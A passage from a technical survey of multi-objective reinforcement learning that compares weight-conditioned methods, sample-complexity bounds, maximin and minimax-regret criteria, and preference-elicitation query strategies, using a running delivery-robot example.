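Q-Pensieve is a weight-conditioned method that reuses earlier snapshots of its own training, and GPI-LS uses generalized policy improvement. The modified method had the highest utility on five of the six tasks, and its deficit on the sixth, the walker, was within the noise. Q-Pensieve had a larger hypervolume than the modified method on the hopper. On two small problems with discrete actions, the modified method came close to the optimum, but an older method, envelope Q-learning, had slightly higher utility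 on both.

Small differences mean little here because the paper's scores for the modified method on the ant range from 3,430 to 3,930 across experiments. The PD-MORL baseline also ran without its usual pretraining, which takes three to five times as many samples. With pretraining, it scored 3,590 on the ant.

The original method lacked both preference-guided exploration, which avoids training on irrelevant latent vectors, and a loss on observed rewards. On the ant, removing the exploration lowered utility from 3,430 to 1,230, and removing the loss instead lowered it to −1,010. Removing the loss was also more damaging on the hopper and the two-objective humanoid.

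The reward-free part still matters, since utility on the ant fell from 3,930 to 1,370 without the consistency loss in another experiment. The method also works well with few training weights. When Chen and colleagues trained it only on equal weights and on each objective alone, its utility on the ant was 3,110, while Q-Pensieve's dropped from 1,810 to 490. The method can also accept a new objective after training, whereas an ordinary weight-conditioned network has no input for the new objective's weight. A hopper trained on speed and energy scored 1,770 when they added jump height, compared with 2,360 when trained on all three.

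### Whether the policy follows the weights

A high hypervolume does not guarantee that users get what they ask for. If a network swapped the two weights, the robot would still use routes A, B and D, so the hypervolume would be the same, but a user who cared only about parcels would get route D, with no parcels.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphAllocBench*, therefore measure whether an objective's value rises with its weight. Their ordering score is a rank correlation, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For weighted sums this is a reasonable test. Suppose V is optimal for w, and V′ for w′. Then w · (V − V′) ≥ 0 and w′ · (V′ − V) ≥ 0, and adding the two gives

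(w′ − w) · (V′ − V) ≥ 0

With two objectives, if raising one objective's weight lowered that objective's value, the other objective's value could not rise either. The new policy would then be no better on either objective, so this never happens with optimal policies if ties are broken sensibly.

In their benchmark problems, an agent allocates a city's resources. Their own policies use a smooth nonlinear utility. On one problem with 100 resources and 100 demands, switching from a standard network to one designed for graphs raised the hypervolume from 7.9 million to 33.7 million but lowered the ordering score from 0.82 to 0.54. They also found that Pareto set learning, another weight-conditioned method, had a high hypervolume on some five-objective problems even though 78% to 91% of its solutions were worse than others it had found. A user who gives that method a single weight vector would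 probably get one of the worse solutions.

Training can also narrow the range of weights a policy learns to follow. Some methods use hindsight relabelling, which replaces the requested weights with the trade-off the agent achieved. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a hopper that falls over within a few dozen steps. Relabelling then replaces whatever weights were requested with the same narrow trade-off.

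### How much data all the weights require

These neural networks are not guaranteed to perform well for every w. Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Under Generative Models*, proves such a guarantee for MDPs with finitely many states and actions. The learner has a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. It is given the reward functions of the m objectives, which lie between 0 and 1, but not the transition probabilities or the weights. With high probability, it must be able to use one dataset to produce, for every w, a policy whose value is within ε of the optimum from every starting state.

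With S states, A actions and H = 1/(1 − γ), the necessary number of simulator calls is, up to logarithmic factors in S, A, H and 1/ε,

(SAH³/ε²) · min{S, log(em)}

where e ≈ 2.718. A single known reward takes about SAH³/ε² calls, so the last factor is the cost of not knowing the weights. Since log(em) = 1 + log m, this factor is about 1.7 for two objectives and 4.0 for twenty. Earlier bounds for this kind of access grew in proportion to m, so they would be ten times as high for twenty objectives as for two.

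The amount of data needed stops growing at S because that much data is enough for every possible reward function. With 100 states and three objectives, preparing for any reward takes about 48 times as much data as preparing for any weights, ignoring constants and the remaining logarithms. Learning for unknown weights is thus a special case of reward-free learning that can require much less data.

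The learner samples every state-action pair equally often and estimates the transition probabilities. When w arrives, it plans in the estimated MDP using the weighted reward. If it is relying on the log(em) bound, it first rounds the weighted reward to one from a finite list.

To build the list, Wang approximates each weighted reward by the average of k objectives, chosen with repetition. With 100 states and five actions, k = 381 is enough to come within 0.1 of any weighted reward at all 500 state-action pairs, however many objectives there are. The list then has at most m³⁸¹ entries. The data needed grows with the logarithm of the list's length, and therefore with log m. Using only a very fine approximation would multiply the data needed by about H²/ε². The proof avoids this by moving from coarse to fine approximations in small steps. This works because the finer corrections vary less and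 are easier to estimate.

A physical robot can't jump to an arbitrary state, so it has to learn from whole episodes. For this setting, *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound of about SAH³ log M/ε² episodes for a list of M known rewards, where H is now the length of an episode. The list does not include mixtures of these rewards, and the delivery robot's route B is optimal only for mixtures. Wu and colleagues' episodic bound for all weights, which appears in Wang's comparison, still grows in proportion to the number of objectives until that number reaches S.

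## Choosing a policy before the weights are known

The methods so far leave the final choice of policy until the weights are known. But the delivery robot may have to leave before its user says how much a parcel is worth in units of battery, in which case the planner needs a rule for choosing one policy for a range of weights.

### Three criteria

Maximin scores each policy by its value under the least favourable weights in the weight set W, and picks the policy with the highest score:

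max over V of min over w ∈ W of w · V

Minimax regret scores each policy by the most the user could lose compared with the best policy for the true weights, and picks the policy with the lowest score:

min over V of max over w ∈ W of [V\*(w) − w · V]

The expected-value criterion needs a prior, a probability distribution over the weights. It picks the policy with the highest average value under that distribution.

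The table compares the robot's options when w can be anything from 0 to 1. The last two rows are random mixtures of routes B and D. The maximin mixture takes B with probability 10/13 and D with probability 3/13, and the regret mixture takes them with probabilities 12/13 and 1/13.

| Policy | Parcels | Battery | Lowest value | Largest regret | Average value if all w are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
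| A | 12 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| C | 3 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 0 | 12 | 5 |
| Maximin mixture | 6.15 | 6.15 | 6.15 | 5.85 | 6.15 |
| Regret mixture | 7.38 | 5.38 | 5.38 | 4.62 | 6.38 |

Route B loses 5 if the user cares only about battery and 4 if the user cares only about parcels. Taking D once in thirteen trips makes both losses 60/13, or about 4.62. The maximin mixture makes the two values equal instead, and a user who cares only about parcels then loses 5.85. These guarantees hold only on average, because a user who cares only about parcels loses 12 whenever the robot takes D.

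Maximin makes sense if the user cannot accept a value below some level. Regan and Boutilier object that it leads to conservative policies, because it penalizes a policy for a low value even when no policy could have done better. Regret counts only losses that another policy would have avoided.

Maximin also depends on where the designer puts the zero of each objective. Suppose the designer penalizes battery used instead of rewarding battery left. The value of every route falls by 10(1 − w), so no user's ranking of the routes changes. But every route now has its lowest value at w = 0, so maximin always picks D, which uses no battery. Regret stays the same, because the best route's value falls by as much as the others'.

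The weakness of minimax regret is that options the robot does not take can affect its choice. Suppose the robot cannot randomize, and a charging station opens on a new route with 0 parcels and 16 units of battery. A user who cares only about battery could now get 16, so B's largest regret rises to 11, while C's stays at 9. The new route has a largest regret of 12. The robot therefore switches from B to C, although neither route has changed. Maximin and expected value never reverse a choice in this way, since they score each policy on its own. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested minimax regret but did not endorse it. The example also shows that a planner limited to deterministic policies cannot confine its search to a convex coverage set, because C is not optimal for any weights.

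Expected value is the easiest criterion to compute for a policy that learns nothing about the reward while it runs. A policy's value is linear in the weights, so its average value is its value at the average weights, and the planner only has to solve one ordinary MDP. Minimax regret is harder to compute in this case, although Regan and Boutilier suggest that it is often easier than expected value.

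The difficulty is choosing the prior. The robot takes B if the prior's mean is 0.55 but A if it is 0.56, and A could lose twice as much as B. Minimax regret needs no prior and bounds the loss for every feasible weight, but it ignores any evidence that some weights are more likely than others.

Some cautious criteria also use a prior. Regan and Boutilier describe Delage and Mannor's percentile criterion as less pessimistic than maximin, but without a bound on the loss. *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2009) considers minimizing a combination of the mean and variance of regret, which also requires a probability model.

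### Computing minimax regret for general rewards

For an IRMDP with feasible rewards R, Regan and Boutilier write minimax regret as a linear program in the policy's occupancy frequencies f:

minimize δ subject to r · g − r · f ≤ δ for every r in R and every policy's frequencies g

with the usual flow conditions on f. Each constraint limits the loss relative to one alternative policy g under one reward r. There are infinitely many constraints, but the planner needs only those in which r is a corner of R and g is optimal for r.

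Dynamic programming does not work here because it would allow a different worst-case reward at each step, but the true reward function is the same throughout.

The feasible set usually has too many corners to list, so Regan and Boutilier generate constraints as needed:

1. Solve the linear program with only the constraints found so far. This gives a policy f and a value δ that may be too low.
2. Find the reward r and policy g that give f its largest regret.
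3. If this regret equals δ, then f is optimal. Otherwise add the constraint for r and g and repeat.

Suppose the planner starts the robot example with A. A's largest regret is 10, at w = 0, where D is best. With only the constraint for w = 0, the program returns D and δ = 0. D's largest regret is 12, at w = 1, where A is best. With the constraint for w = 1 added, the program returns the regret mixture and δ = 60/13. No weight gives that mixture a regret above 60/13, so the algorithm stops.

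The second step takes the most computation because r and g are both unknown, so r · g contains products of unknowns. Regan and Boutilier formulate this step as a mixed-integer program with a yes-or-no variable for each action in each state. The time to solve it grows faster than linearly with the number of states, so exact computation is feasible only for small MDPs. When they let the yes-or-no variables take fractional values, each computation took under three seconds on a resource-allocation problem with 90 states and 10 actions. In tests on random MDPs, the average error in minimax regret was well under 10%. The approximate answer can be too low but never too high, so it does not give the user a guarantee.

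A year later, Regan and Boutilier replaced the mixed-integer program with small linear programs, one for each nondominated policy. πWitness can compute these policies in advance. Checking them is enough because the alternative policy g that causes the largest regret is optimal for some feasible reward. Each linear program finds the reward that most favours its policy over f.

On random MDPs with three to seven states and five actions, Xu and Mannor's single large linear program, which lists all the nondominated policies at once, took more than 100 seconds when there were over 1,000 of them. Generating constraints from the nondominated policies took about a tenth as long as the mixed-integer method. In larger MDPs with 256 states, computing minimax regret from the first 500 policies took under 0.4 seconds on average. These times exclude finding the policies, which needs to be done only once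 but, as Oh and Kim found, takes up most of the total running time.

A partial set of policies can miss the alternative that causes the largest regret. Let ε be the most a user who knows the reward can lose by choosing only from the partial set. Regan and Boutilier prove that the computed minimax regret is too low by at most ε, and that the chosen policy's largest regret is within 2ε of the true minimum. The second bound can be tightened to ε, because adding the missing policies raises any policy's largest regret by at most ε, and the computed minimum is no higher than the true one.

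Xu and Mannor proved that computing a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard in general. Much of the difficulty comes from the number of corners of the uncertainty set. For linear programs with an uncertain objective, minimizing the largest regret is NP-hard if each coefficient has its own interval, but takes polynomial time if the planner has a finite list of possible objectives (Averbakh and Lebedev, cited in Mastin, Jaillet and Chin, *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty*). *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (2024) notes that the interval version is strongly NP-hard, meaning that it stays hard when all the numbers are small.

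Allowing random choices does not remove this difficulty for MDPs, although Mastin and colleagues show that it does for many problems of selecting items with uncertain costs. In those problems, an alternative either uses an item or does not, and this determines whether a high or a low cost is worst for the planner. In an MDP, the worst reward for an action depends on whether the alternative policy takes it more often than the planner's, and these frequencies can take many values.

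### Why unknown weights are easier

Regan and Boutilier point out that including every corner of the feasible set in the linear program gives minimax regret exactly. The consequence for unknown weights takes only a short derivation. For a fixed policy, the regret V\*(w) − w · V is a convex function of w, because V\* is convex and w · V is linear. A convex function on a polytope is largest at a corner. If the weight set has corners u₁, …, u_k, the planner can therefore solve

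minimize δ subject to V\*(uⱼ) − uⱼ · Φᵀf ≤ δ for j = 1, …, k

with the flow conditions on f. It finds each V\*(uⱼ) beforehand by solving an ordinary MDP.

If the planner knows nothing about the weights, the weight set has only d corners, each with all the weight on one objective. So d ordinary MDPs and one linear program are enough. With 100 states, 5 actions and three objectives, the planner solves three MDPs and a program with 501 variables. It does not need a coverage set, however large that set might be. If Vᵢ\* is the highest achievable value of objective i, the largest regret is simply

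max over i of (Vᵢ\* − Vᵢ)

The minimax-regret policy thus comes as close as possible to the best value on every objective at once. For the robot, the best values are 12 parcels and 10 units of battery, and the regret mixture falls 4.62 short of each.

This does not contradict the hardness result, which also covers feasible sets with far more corners, such as a box of separate reward intervals.

The number of corners can grow when the user provides information. If each answer adds one linear constraint, then after q answers:

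- with two objectives, the weight set is still an interval with two corners;
- with three, it is a polygon with at most 3 + q corners;
- with four, it has at most 4 + 2q corners.

In general, the maximum number of corners grows in proportion to q^⌊(d − 1)/2⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. After 20 answers, there are at most 23 corners with three objectives, 44 with four, and 14,674 with nine. With that many, the planner can go back to generating constraints. If it already has a coverage set, it can find a policy's largest regret without listing any corners, by solving one small linear program for each policy in the set.

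An even simpler method is to average the corners of the weight set and solve the MDP for those weights. Aissi and colleagues had analysed this kind of averaging, and Mastin and colleagues give a new proof that it comes within a factor of k of the minimax regret when there are k scenarios. The argument also works for an MDP whose weight set has k corners. The best policy for the average weights minimises the sum of regrets at the corners. Its largest regret is at most this sum, which is at most k times the minimax regret. For the robot, the average weights are (1/2, 1/2), which give route B. Route B's regret is 5, well below the guaranteed limit of 9.23.

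Some deterministic policy is always optimal for the average weights, so randomizing can reduce the largest regret by at most a factor of k, the number of objectives. But finding the best deterministic policy may be hard even with two objectives. Suppose the process starts in one of n states, with probabilities proportional to n given whole numbers. In each state the agent gives one unit of reward to one of the two objectives, and the process ends. A deterministic policy has a largest regret of 1/2 exactly when it divides the numbers into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether such a division exists is NP-complete. A stochastic policy achieves 1/2 by tossing a fair coin in every state to choose the objective.

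A policy can have low regret even when the planner does not know the weights exactly. If the user reveals that w is at least 0.6, route A has no regret, although w could still be anything from 0.6 to 1. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) warns that a regret guarantee for one set of policies does not generally hold for another. For example, if a new route offered 10 parcels and 7 units of battery, A could have a regret of up to 1.6.

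The paper shows how to define regret so that it does measure knowledge of the weights. It rescales weight vectors to length one and lets the planner choose among all such vectors instead of among policies. The loss from acting on û when the true vector is u is then

1 − u · û = ½‖u − û‖²

so a regret of at most ε²/2 means that û is within ε of the truth. This demands more information than choosing a good policy for one MDP, but the planner can reuse the estimate when the available policies change.

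### Max-min multi-objective learning

If nothing is known about the weights, the worst case for a policy puts all the weight on the objective with the lowest value. The maximin policy therefore maximizes min(V₁, …, V_d), and a single linear program can find it. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) study the same problem in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, but their aim is to treat the objectives fairly, since a policy with a high weighted sum can still do very badly on one of them.

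They use the dual of the linear program, which shows that

max over V of min over i of Vᵢ = min over w of V\*(w)

For the robot, V\* is lowest at w = 5/13, where it equals 80/13, or 6.15, the value that the maximin mixture guarantees. A learner that does not know the transition probabilities can therefore search for the weights at which the best achievable value is lowest. Because V\* is convex, any local minimum the search finds is also the global minimum. Finding these weights is not enough to determine the right policy, because B and D tie there and each guarantees less than the mixture. Park and colleagues add a bonus for random choices, which makes the policy unique. On their tasks, the resulting algorithm achieved better worst-objective values than existing methods.

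*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion* (Byeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the weights. *Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion* (Park, Nam and colleagues, 2026) adds constraints that the policy has to satisfy, and supports its method with a convergence analysis and experiments on small problems.

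In fairness problems, each objective may have a natural zero, such as a person receiving nothing, but when the weights are unknown, the zero is often arbitrary. This is a reason to prefer minimax regret, which max-min methods can also compute. The designer first finds each Vᵢ\*, then subtracts (1 − γ)Vᵢ\* from every reward for objective i. Over an infinite discounted run, these subtractions add up to Vᵢ\*, so the value of objective i becomes Vᵢ − Vᵢ\*. Maximizing the lowest of these values is the same as minimizing the largest regret over all weights.

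### Preparing a few policies

Sometimes the weights become known before the policy runs, but too late to plan for them. The planner can prepare several policies in advance and choose one once the weights are known. There may be reasons to keep the set small. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, give two examples: a rescue team has to practise its plans, and each treatment protocol needs clinical validation.

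Lutz and colleagues consider a planner with a finite list of MDPs, which may differ in their transition probabilities as well as their rewards. The planner prepares k deterministic policies, then learns which MDP is the true one and runs the best of the k. It chooses the policies to minimize the largest regret over the list. Lutz and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard even for k = 1. Their exact algorithm, KAPS, divides the MDPs into k groups and finds one policy for each group. It discards partial solutions that it can show will not beat the best solution found so far.

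With one policy and a five-minute limit, KAPS achieved the lowest regret of any method on 11 of 13 test problems and came within 0.01 of the lowest on the other two. In further tests, adding a second policy always reduced regret the most, and two policies eliminated regret on a power-management problem and a navigation problem. With k = 2, KAPS solved maintenance problems with about 500 states, or with 100 different MDPs, in around 100 seconds.

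The same pattern holds for the robot. Its largest regret is 5 with one deterministic route, 0.91 with two (A and D) and zero with three. But a finite list of weights can understate the largest regret when the planner prepares more than one policy. With A and D prepared, regret is zero at both corners of the weight set and largest between them, at w = 5/11. The convexity argument fails because the regret is now V\*(w) minus the value of the best prepared policy, which is also convex in w, and the difference of two convex functions need not be convex. If KAPS received only the two corners as its list of MDPs, it would report zero regret for A and D.

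*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) builds small sets of policies for another kind of uncertainty. Each objective represents a different stakeholder, and the planner does not know how to combine their values. The possible ways to combine them form a continuous family of averages, from the plain average to the minimum. For every average in the family, the paper's algorithm guarantees that the set contains a policy within a chosen factor of the optimum.

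The closest match to unknown weights is a method called PALM, which Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) present in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*. They train large language models with separate rewards for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. Training a model for every possible weighting would be too expensive, so PALM finds a small set that contains, for every w, a policy worth at least

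(1 − ε)V\*(w) − δ

where ε and δ are the chosen tolerances. This is a convex coverage set with some loss allowed. The training objective can also include a penalty for straying from the original model. The penalty does not depend on w, so V\* remains convex.

PALM lays a grid over the weights, with spacing proportional to each weight except near zero, where proportional spacing would need too many points. It trains a new model only where it cannot show that the existing ones are good enough, then removes redundant models. Its sets of models generally had lower losses on new weights than sets of the same size built from evenly spaced or random weights.

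Unlike optimistic linear support, PALM comes with a limit on the size of the set that is known in advance:

d · (2 + (6/μ) log(1/α))^(d−1)

where μ and α control the proportional and the absolute error. This limit is loose. With μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, which allow a proportional loss of up to 20% plus an absolute error, it is 556 policies for two objectives and more than 230,000 for three. The practical case for PALM therefore rests on the experiments more than on the size guarantee.

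## Questions chosen while planning

If the planner can reach the user before the robot leaves, it can ask a question instead of settling for a compromise. For example, it can ask whether the user would rather have 8 parcels and 5 units of battery, the value vector of route B, or no parcels and 10 units of battery, the value vector of route D. The two routes are equally good at w = 5/13, so a user who prefers B has a w of at least 5/13, and a user who prefers D has a w of at most 5/13.

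If a user prefers value vector V to V′, the weights w satisfy w · (V − V′) ≥ 0. This inequality is linear in w, so each answer cuts the weight set along a flat boundary, and the planner keeps the side that satisfies the inequality.

If the user picks D, the robot can leave, because D is optimal for every w from 0 to 5/13. The planner only has to identify the policy that is optimal for the true weights, so it makes no difference whether w is 0.1 or 0.3. If the user picks B, w is between 5/13 and 1, where either A or B could be best. Minimax regret then falls from 4.62 to 1.11, which the robot achieves by taking A with probability 13/18 and B otherwise. Asking "A or B?" next reduces minimax regret to zero.

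*RIGA* (2023) describes the general procedure for choosing among solutions with several objectives. The planner asks questions one at a time until minimax regret drops below a tolerance, so the user knows at the end how far the chosen solution could fall short of the best one. With a tolerance of zero, the procedure ends with an optimal solution. But this kind of procedure has no advance limit on the number of questions, as *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* points out about an early regret-based method.

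The sequence above follows the current-solution rule, under which the user compares the planner's current recommendation with the alternative that gives it the largest regret. If the robot cannot randomize, the planner would first recommend B, whose largest regret is against D. After the user answers "B", the planner would recommend A, whose largest regret is against B. Other first questions are possible.

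| First question | Value of w at the boundary | Minimax regret after the less helpful answer | Questions needed to find the best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 5/9 | 1.54 | 1 if A, 2 if B |
| A or D? | 5/11 | 0.77 | 2 |
| B or D? | 5/13 | 1.11 | 1 if D, 2 if B |

A planner that looks only one question ahead would choose "A or D?", because it guarantees the lowest regret after one answer. That is the right choice if the user accepts a loss of 0.8, and no second question is then necessary, but it is the worst of the three questions if the user wants the best route, because B remains possible after either answer. *UCP-Networks* (2013), which proposes such a one-step procedure, acknowledges that it can also overlook a sequence of questions that would reduce regret if no single question in the sequence does so.

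### Questions about single rewards

Regan and Boutilier studied questions for IRMDPs in which every state-action pair has its own reward interval. Their bound queries have the form "Is r(s, a) at least b?", where b is the midpoint of the interval, so either answer halves it. In the pump example, the reward for resting lies between −2 and −1, so the planner would ask whether it is at least −1.5.

A standard gamble can replace the question, so the user does not have to think in numbers. Suppose the worst outcome is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. The user chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability b and the worst otherwise. The gamble is worth b, so a user who prefers the certain outcome values that outcome at b or more. If the user is unsure, the planner can assume the outcome's value is close to b.

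They compared two rules for choosing which reward to ask about. The halve-largest-gap rule picks the reward with the widest interval. The current-solution rule, adapted to single rewards, multiplies the width of each reward's interval by the occupancy frequency of its state-action pair, and picks the reward with the largest product. It uses the frequencies of two policies, the current minimax-regret policy and the alternative that gives it the largest regret. A reward with an interval of width 10 that both policies collect 0.1 times scores 1, whereas one with an interval of width 2 that either policy collects 6 times scores 12. If neither policy collects a reward, asking about it will not reduce minimax regret.

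Their first experiment used 20 random MDPs with ten states and five actions, so each had 50 unknown rewards. A simulated user answered every question correctly. With the current-solution rule, minimax regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. The policy was already nearly optimal after fewer than 50 questions, and the rest served to prove it.

With the current-solution rule, the reward intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length at the end. The halve-largest-gap rule cut this to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. The current-solution rule led to no questions about most rewards and up to eight about a few important ones. It also worked better with minimax regret than with maximin. After the first few questions, the minimax-regret policies had better worst-case values than those of planners that used maximin throughout, because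 the regret-based questions were more informative.

The second experiment was a computing task in which two servers share three units of resources while demand changes. It has 90 states and 10 actions, so there are 900 rewards. To answer a question, a server must run its own optimization and simulation, which take a lot of computation, so the number of questions matters even though no person is involved. After 200 questions, minimax regret was almost zero. By then, the questions chosen by the current-solution rule had covered only 12% of the rewards on average, compared with 68% when the same rule was used with maximin. The planner used the fast approximation from the previous section, which can underestimate regret, but the true loss was also close to zero.

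The experiment did not use the structure of the reward, which is the sum of the two servers' utilities minus the cost of moving resources. Each server has three demand levels and can hold from zero to three units, so there are only 24 utilities to learn, plus the costs. A planner that used this structure would learn about many of the 900 rewards from each answer.

Halving intervals is also inefficient when the planner can compare policies directly. Suppose the robot's user has w = 0.39, just inside the range where B is optimal. If the planner starts with "Is w at least 1/2?" and halves the range each time, it needs eight questions to prove that B is best. Two comparisons between routes are enough, because they split the range exactly where the best route changes. But this advantage disappears if the user accepts a small loss. After three halvings, w is between 0.375 and 0.5, where B is at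 most 0.125 worse than the best route.

### Interactive value iteration

Weng and Zanuttini's interactive value iteration asks the user questions during planning. It applies to rewards whose order is known, and gives each state a vector of reward counts instead of a single value. To update a state, the planner must find the action with the best vector. It first applies the two dominance tests described earlier, the "or better" counts and the linear program, and asks the user only if neither test determines which vector is best.

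Suppose the rewards are poor, fair and good, worth 0, x and 1. If one action leads to one poor and one good outcome, and another leads to two fair ones, the planner asks the user which action they prefer. If they prefer the first, then 1 ≥ 2x, so x is at most 1/2. The planner keeps this constraint and may be able to reuse it in other states and later sweeps. Weng and Zanuttini prove that the number of questions needed to find an optimal policy is at most polynomial in the size of the problem.

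The original version queries the user as soon as two vectors are incomparable, so some of its questions are unnecessary. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* makes three changes.

The planner computes the vectors for all actions before asking any questions. If two actions are incomparable but a third is better than both, the planner doesn't need to ask which of the two is better.

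It then collects the open questions from all states and asks the most informative one first. One way to find that question is to draw 5,000 reward functions that fit the answers so far and pick the question that divides them most evenly. Two other measures of informativeness worked about as well.

Finally, the planner allows small errors in early sweeps, when the vectors are still far from their final values. In sweep t, it discards a vector if it could be better than another by at most e⁻ᵗ. This limit falls from 0.37 in the first sweep to less than 0.0001 by the tenth, so the result still converges to the optimum.

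The table shows the average number of questions over 20 runs as the changes are added one after another. The first task is the computing task with 90 states. In the second, an assistant guides a person with dementia through an activity such as handwashing, and must help enough without being intrusive.

| Version | Computing task | Dementia-care task |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 188.7 | 169.9 |
| Delayed questions | 108.9 | 114.7 |
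| Most informative first | 86.9 | 77.9 |
| Early errors allowed | 66.3 | 71.2 |

In random MDPs with 300 states and ten reward levels, the changes together reduced the number of questions from about 120 to about 40. The number of reward levels mattered much more than the number of states, as one would expect, since it determines how many weights are unknown.

Benabbou and Perny, in *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems*, add a tolerance to this kind of procedure. Their planner works backwards through a decision tree and keeps one plan at each decision. If the user accepts a total loss of δ and no path contains more than η decisions, the planner asks questions at each decision until minimax regret there is at most δ/η. The total loss along any path is then at most δ. For example, with a tolerance of 0.1 and at most five decisions on a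 path, each decision may lose up to 0.02. The planner doesn't need to reconsider plans it discarded earlier, because dominated plans remain dominated after new answers.

The planner can also delay questions for several sweeps and keep a set of vectors in each state in the meantime, though these sets can grow very quickly. In preliminary tests in *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration*, a delay of three sweeps reduced the number of questions to about 25 for random MDPs with 50 states and ten reward levels. If the planner asks nothing until the end, it is running convex hull value iteration, and the questions serve only to search the finished set.

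### Searching a set computed in advance

Alizadeh and colleagues delay all questions in this way, although they compute an approximate set with the method described earlier. The planner computes the set once for all users. For each new user, it draws 1,000 random weight vectors from the weight set and finds the pair of policies that divides them most evenly. It asks the user to compare these two policies, then removes the loser and any other policies that the answer shows to be dominated. It repeats this until one policy is left.

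Their comparison with the original interactive value iteration used five random MDPs and 50 simulated users. The table gives averages for a tolerance of 0.1. The error is the value lost compared with the best policy.

| Objectives | Policies in the set | Questions (search) | Questions (interactive value iteration) | Error (search) | Error (interactive value iteration) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.5 | 17.8 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
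| 3 | 154 | 16.0 | 42.2 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 32 | 15.7 | 67.8 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

With two objectives, the policies' regions are neighbouring intervals, so the search can repeatedly halve the set of candidates. Three yes-or-no answers can tell eight policies apart, and the method needed slightly fewer on average. With three objectives, seven or eight answers could in principle identify one of 154 policies, but the search needed 16 because few comparisons between two policies split the remaining policies evenly.

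The search's advantage over interactive value iteration is probably smaller than it appears in the table. The 2015 changes reduced the number of questions by 58% and 65% on the two tasks above. A similar reduction here would cut 42 questions to between 15 and 18, about as many as the search needed. With two objectives, the search would still need far fewer questions. Both methods have similar errors, so the approximate set cannot be the only source of error.

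For a single user, computing the whole set may be wasteful, since the first answer can make most of it irrelevant. Regan and Boutilier therefore start with a small set and change it as answers arrive. Before the first question, the planner computes a partial set with a known error ε, the most a user could lose by choosing only from that set. After each answer, it removes the policies that are no longer optimal for any feasible reward and uses the freed space for new ones. Checking a policy is often quick, because the planner can keep it without further tests if it has stored a reward for which the policy is optimal and that reward is still feasible. The planner stops asking questions when the computed minimax regret plus ε is below the tolerance, so the guarantee holds even though the set is incomplete.

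They tested this on a version of the dementia-care task, with bound queries and the current-solution rule. The reward sums terms for finishing the task, making progress, delays and prompts, which leaves 12 unknown numbers. The initial set contained less than 5% of the nondominated policies, so that computing minimax regret took at most a second. While waiting for each answer, the planner had ten seconds to improve the set. It found the optimal policy after about 60 questions, or five per unknown number. With a fixed set, the guarantee stopped improving after about 40 questions, at 18% of the initial regret. Reaching 20% took about 12 questions with the changing set and almost 35 with the fixed one.

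Multi-objective planning provides a set of policies that the planner can compute before it has any users and reuse for all of them. Preference elicitation adds a way to choose questions and a rule for stopping while more than one policy remains. Alizadeh and colleagues' search could use the same rule. Without it, their method would ask the robot's user a second question after "A or D?", although the remaining regret is at most 0.77.

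### What the user has to judge

The number of questions is a poor measure of effort when the questions differ in difficulty.

| Procedure | Example of a question | What the user judges |
|---|---|---|
| Bound queries | Is resting the pump worth at least −1.5? | One reward against a number |
| Interactive value iteration | Is one poor and one good outcome at least as good as two fair ones? | Two bags of rewards |
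| Search over a precomputed set | 8 parcels and 5 units of battery, or no parcels and 10 units? | Two value vectors |

The researchers disagree about which kind of question is easiest to answer. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* describes bound queries as potentially hard and comparisons as much less demanding. Benabbou and Perny consider comparisons between plans difficult, because each plan can have many possible outcomes, so they ask about simple gambles instead. The experiments in this section do not settle the disagreement, because simulated users answer every question with equal ease.

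Regan and Boutilier describe a trade-off between types of query. A bound query can lead people to confuse a state's immediate reward with its long-term value. Comparing whole policies avoids this problem but takes more thought. Comparing two courses of events also avoids it, but the events may include irrelevant detail. Regan and Boutilier suggest summaries that count the events that matter, and a value vector provides such a summary. If there are only two or three objectives, the summary is short however long the process runs.

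Discounting can make the summary hard to read. In the earlier example of sport and art, the user would have to compare 10 discounted days of biking with 5.26 of biking and 4.74 of exhibitions. Multiplying both vectors by 1 − γ turns these totals into shares without changing the preference. The user then chooses between all sport and a mix of 53% sport and 47% art.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2017), in *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, give a reason to ask users to compare policies, even if the comparison is difficult. They consider a robot that has a prior over reward functions and can ask only one question, with k possible answers. Whatever the question, the robot would have a best policy to follow after each answer. It would do at least as well by asking the user to choose among those k policies, so some choice among k policies is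 always an optimal question.

For the delivery robot, suppose all values of w are equally likely. If it asks nothing, its best choice is route B, which averages 6.5. If it asks "A or D?", it can expect 8.27, close to the 8.35 it would get if it knew w. So "A or D?" is the best question if the robot can ask only once, even though it is the worst for finding the best route with certainty.

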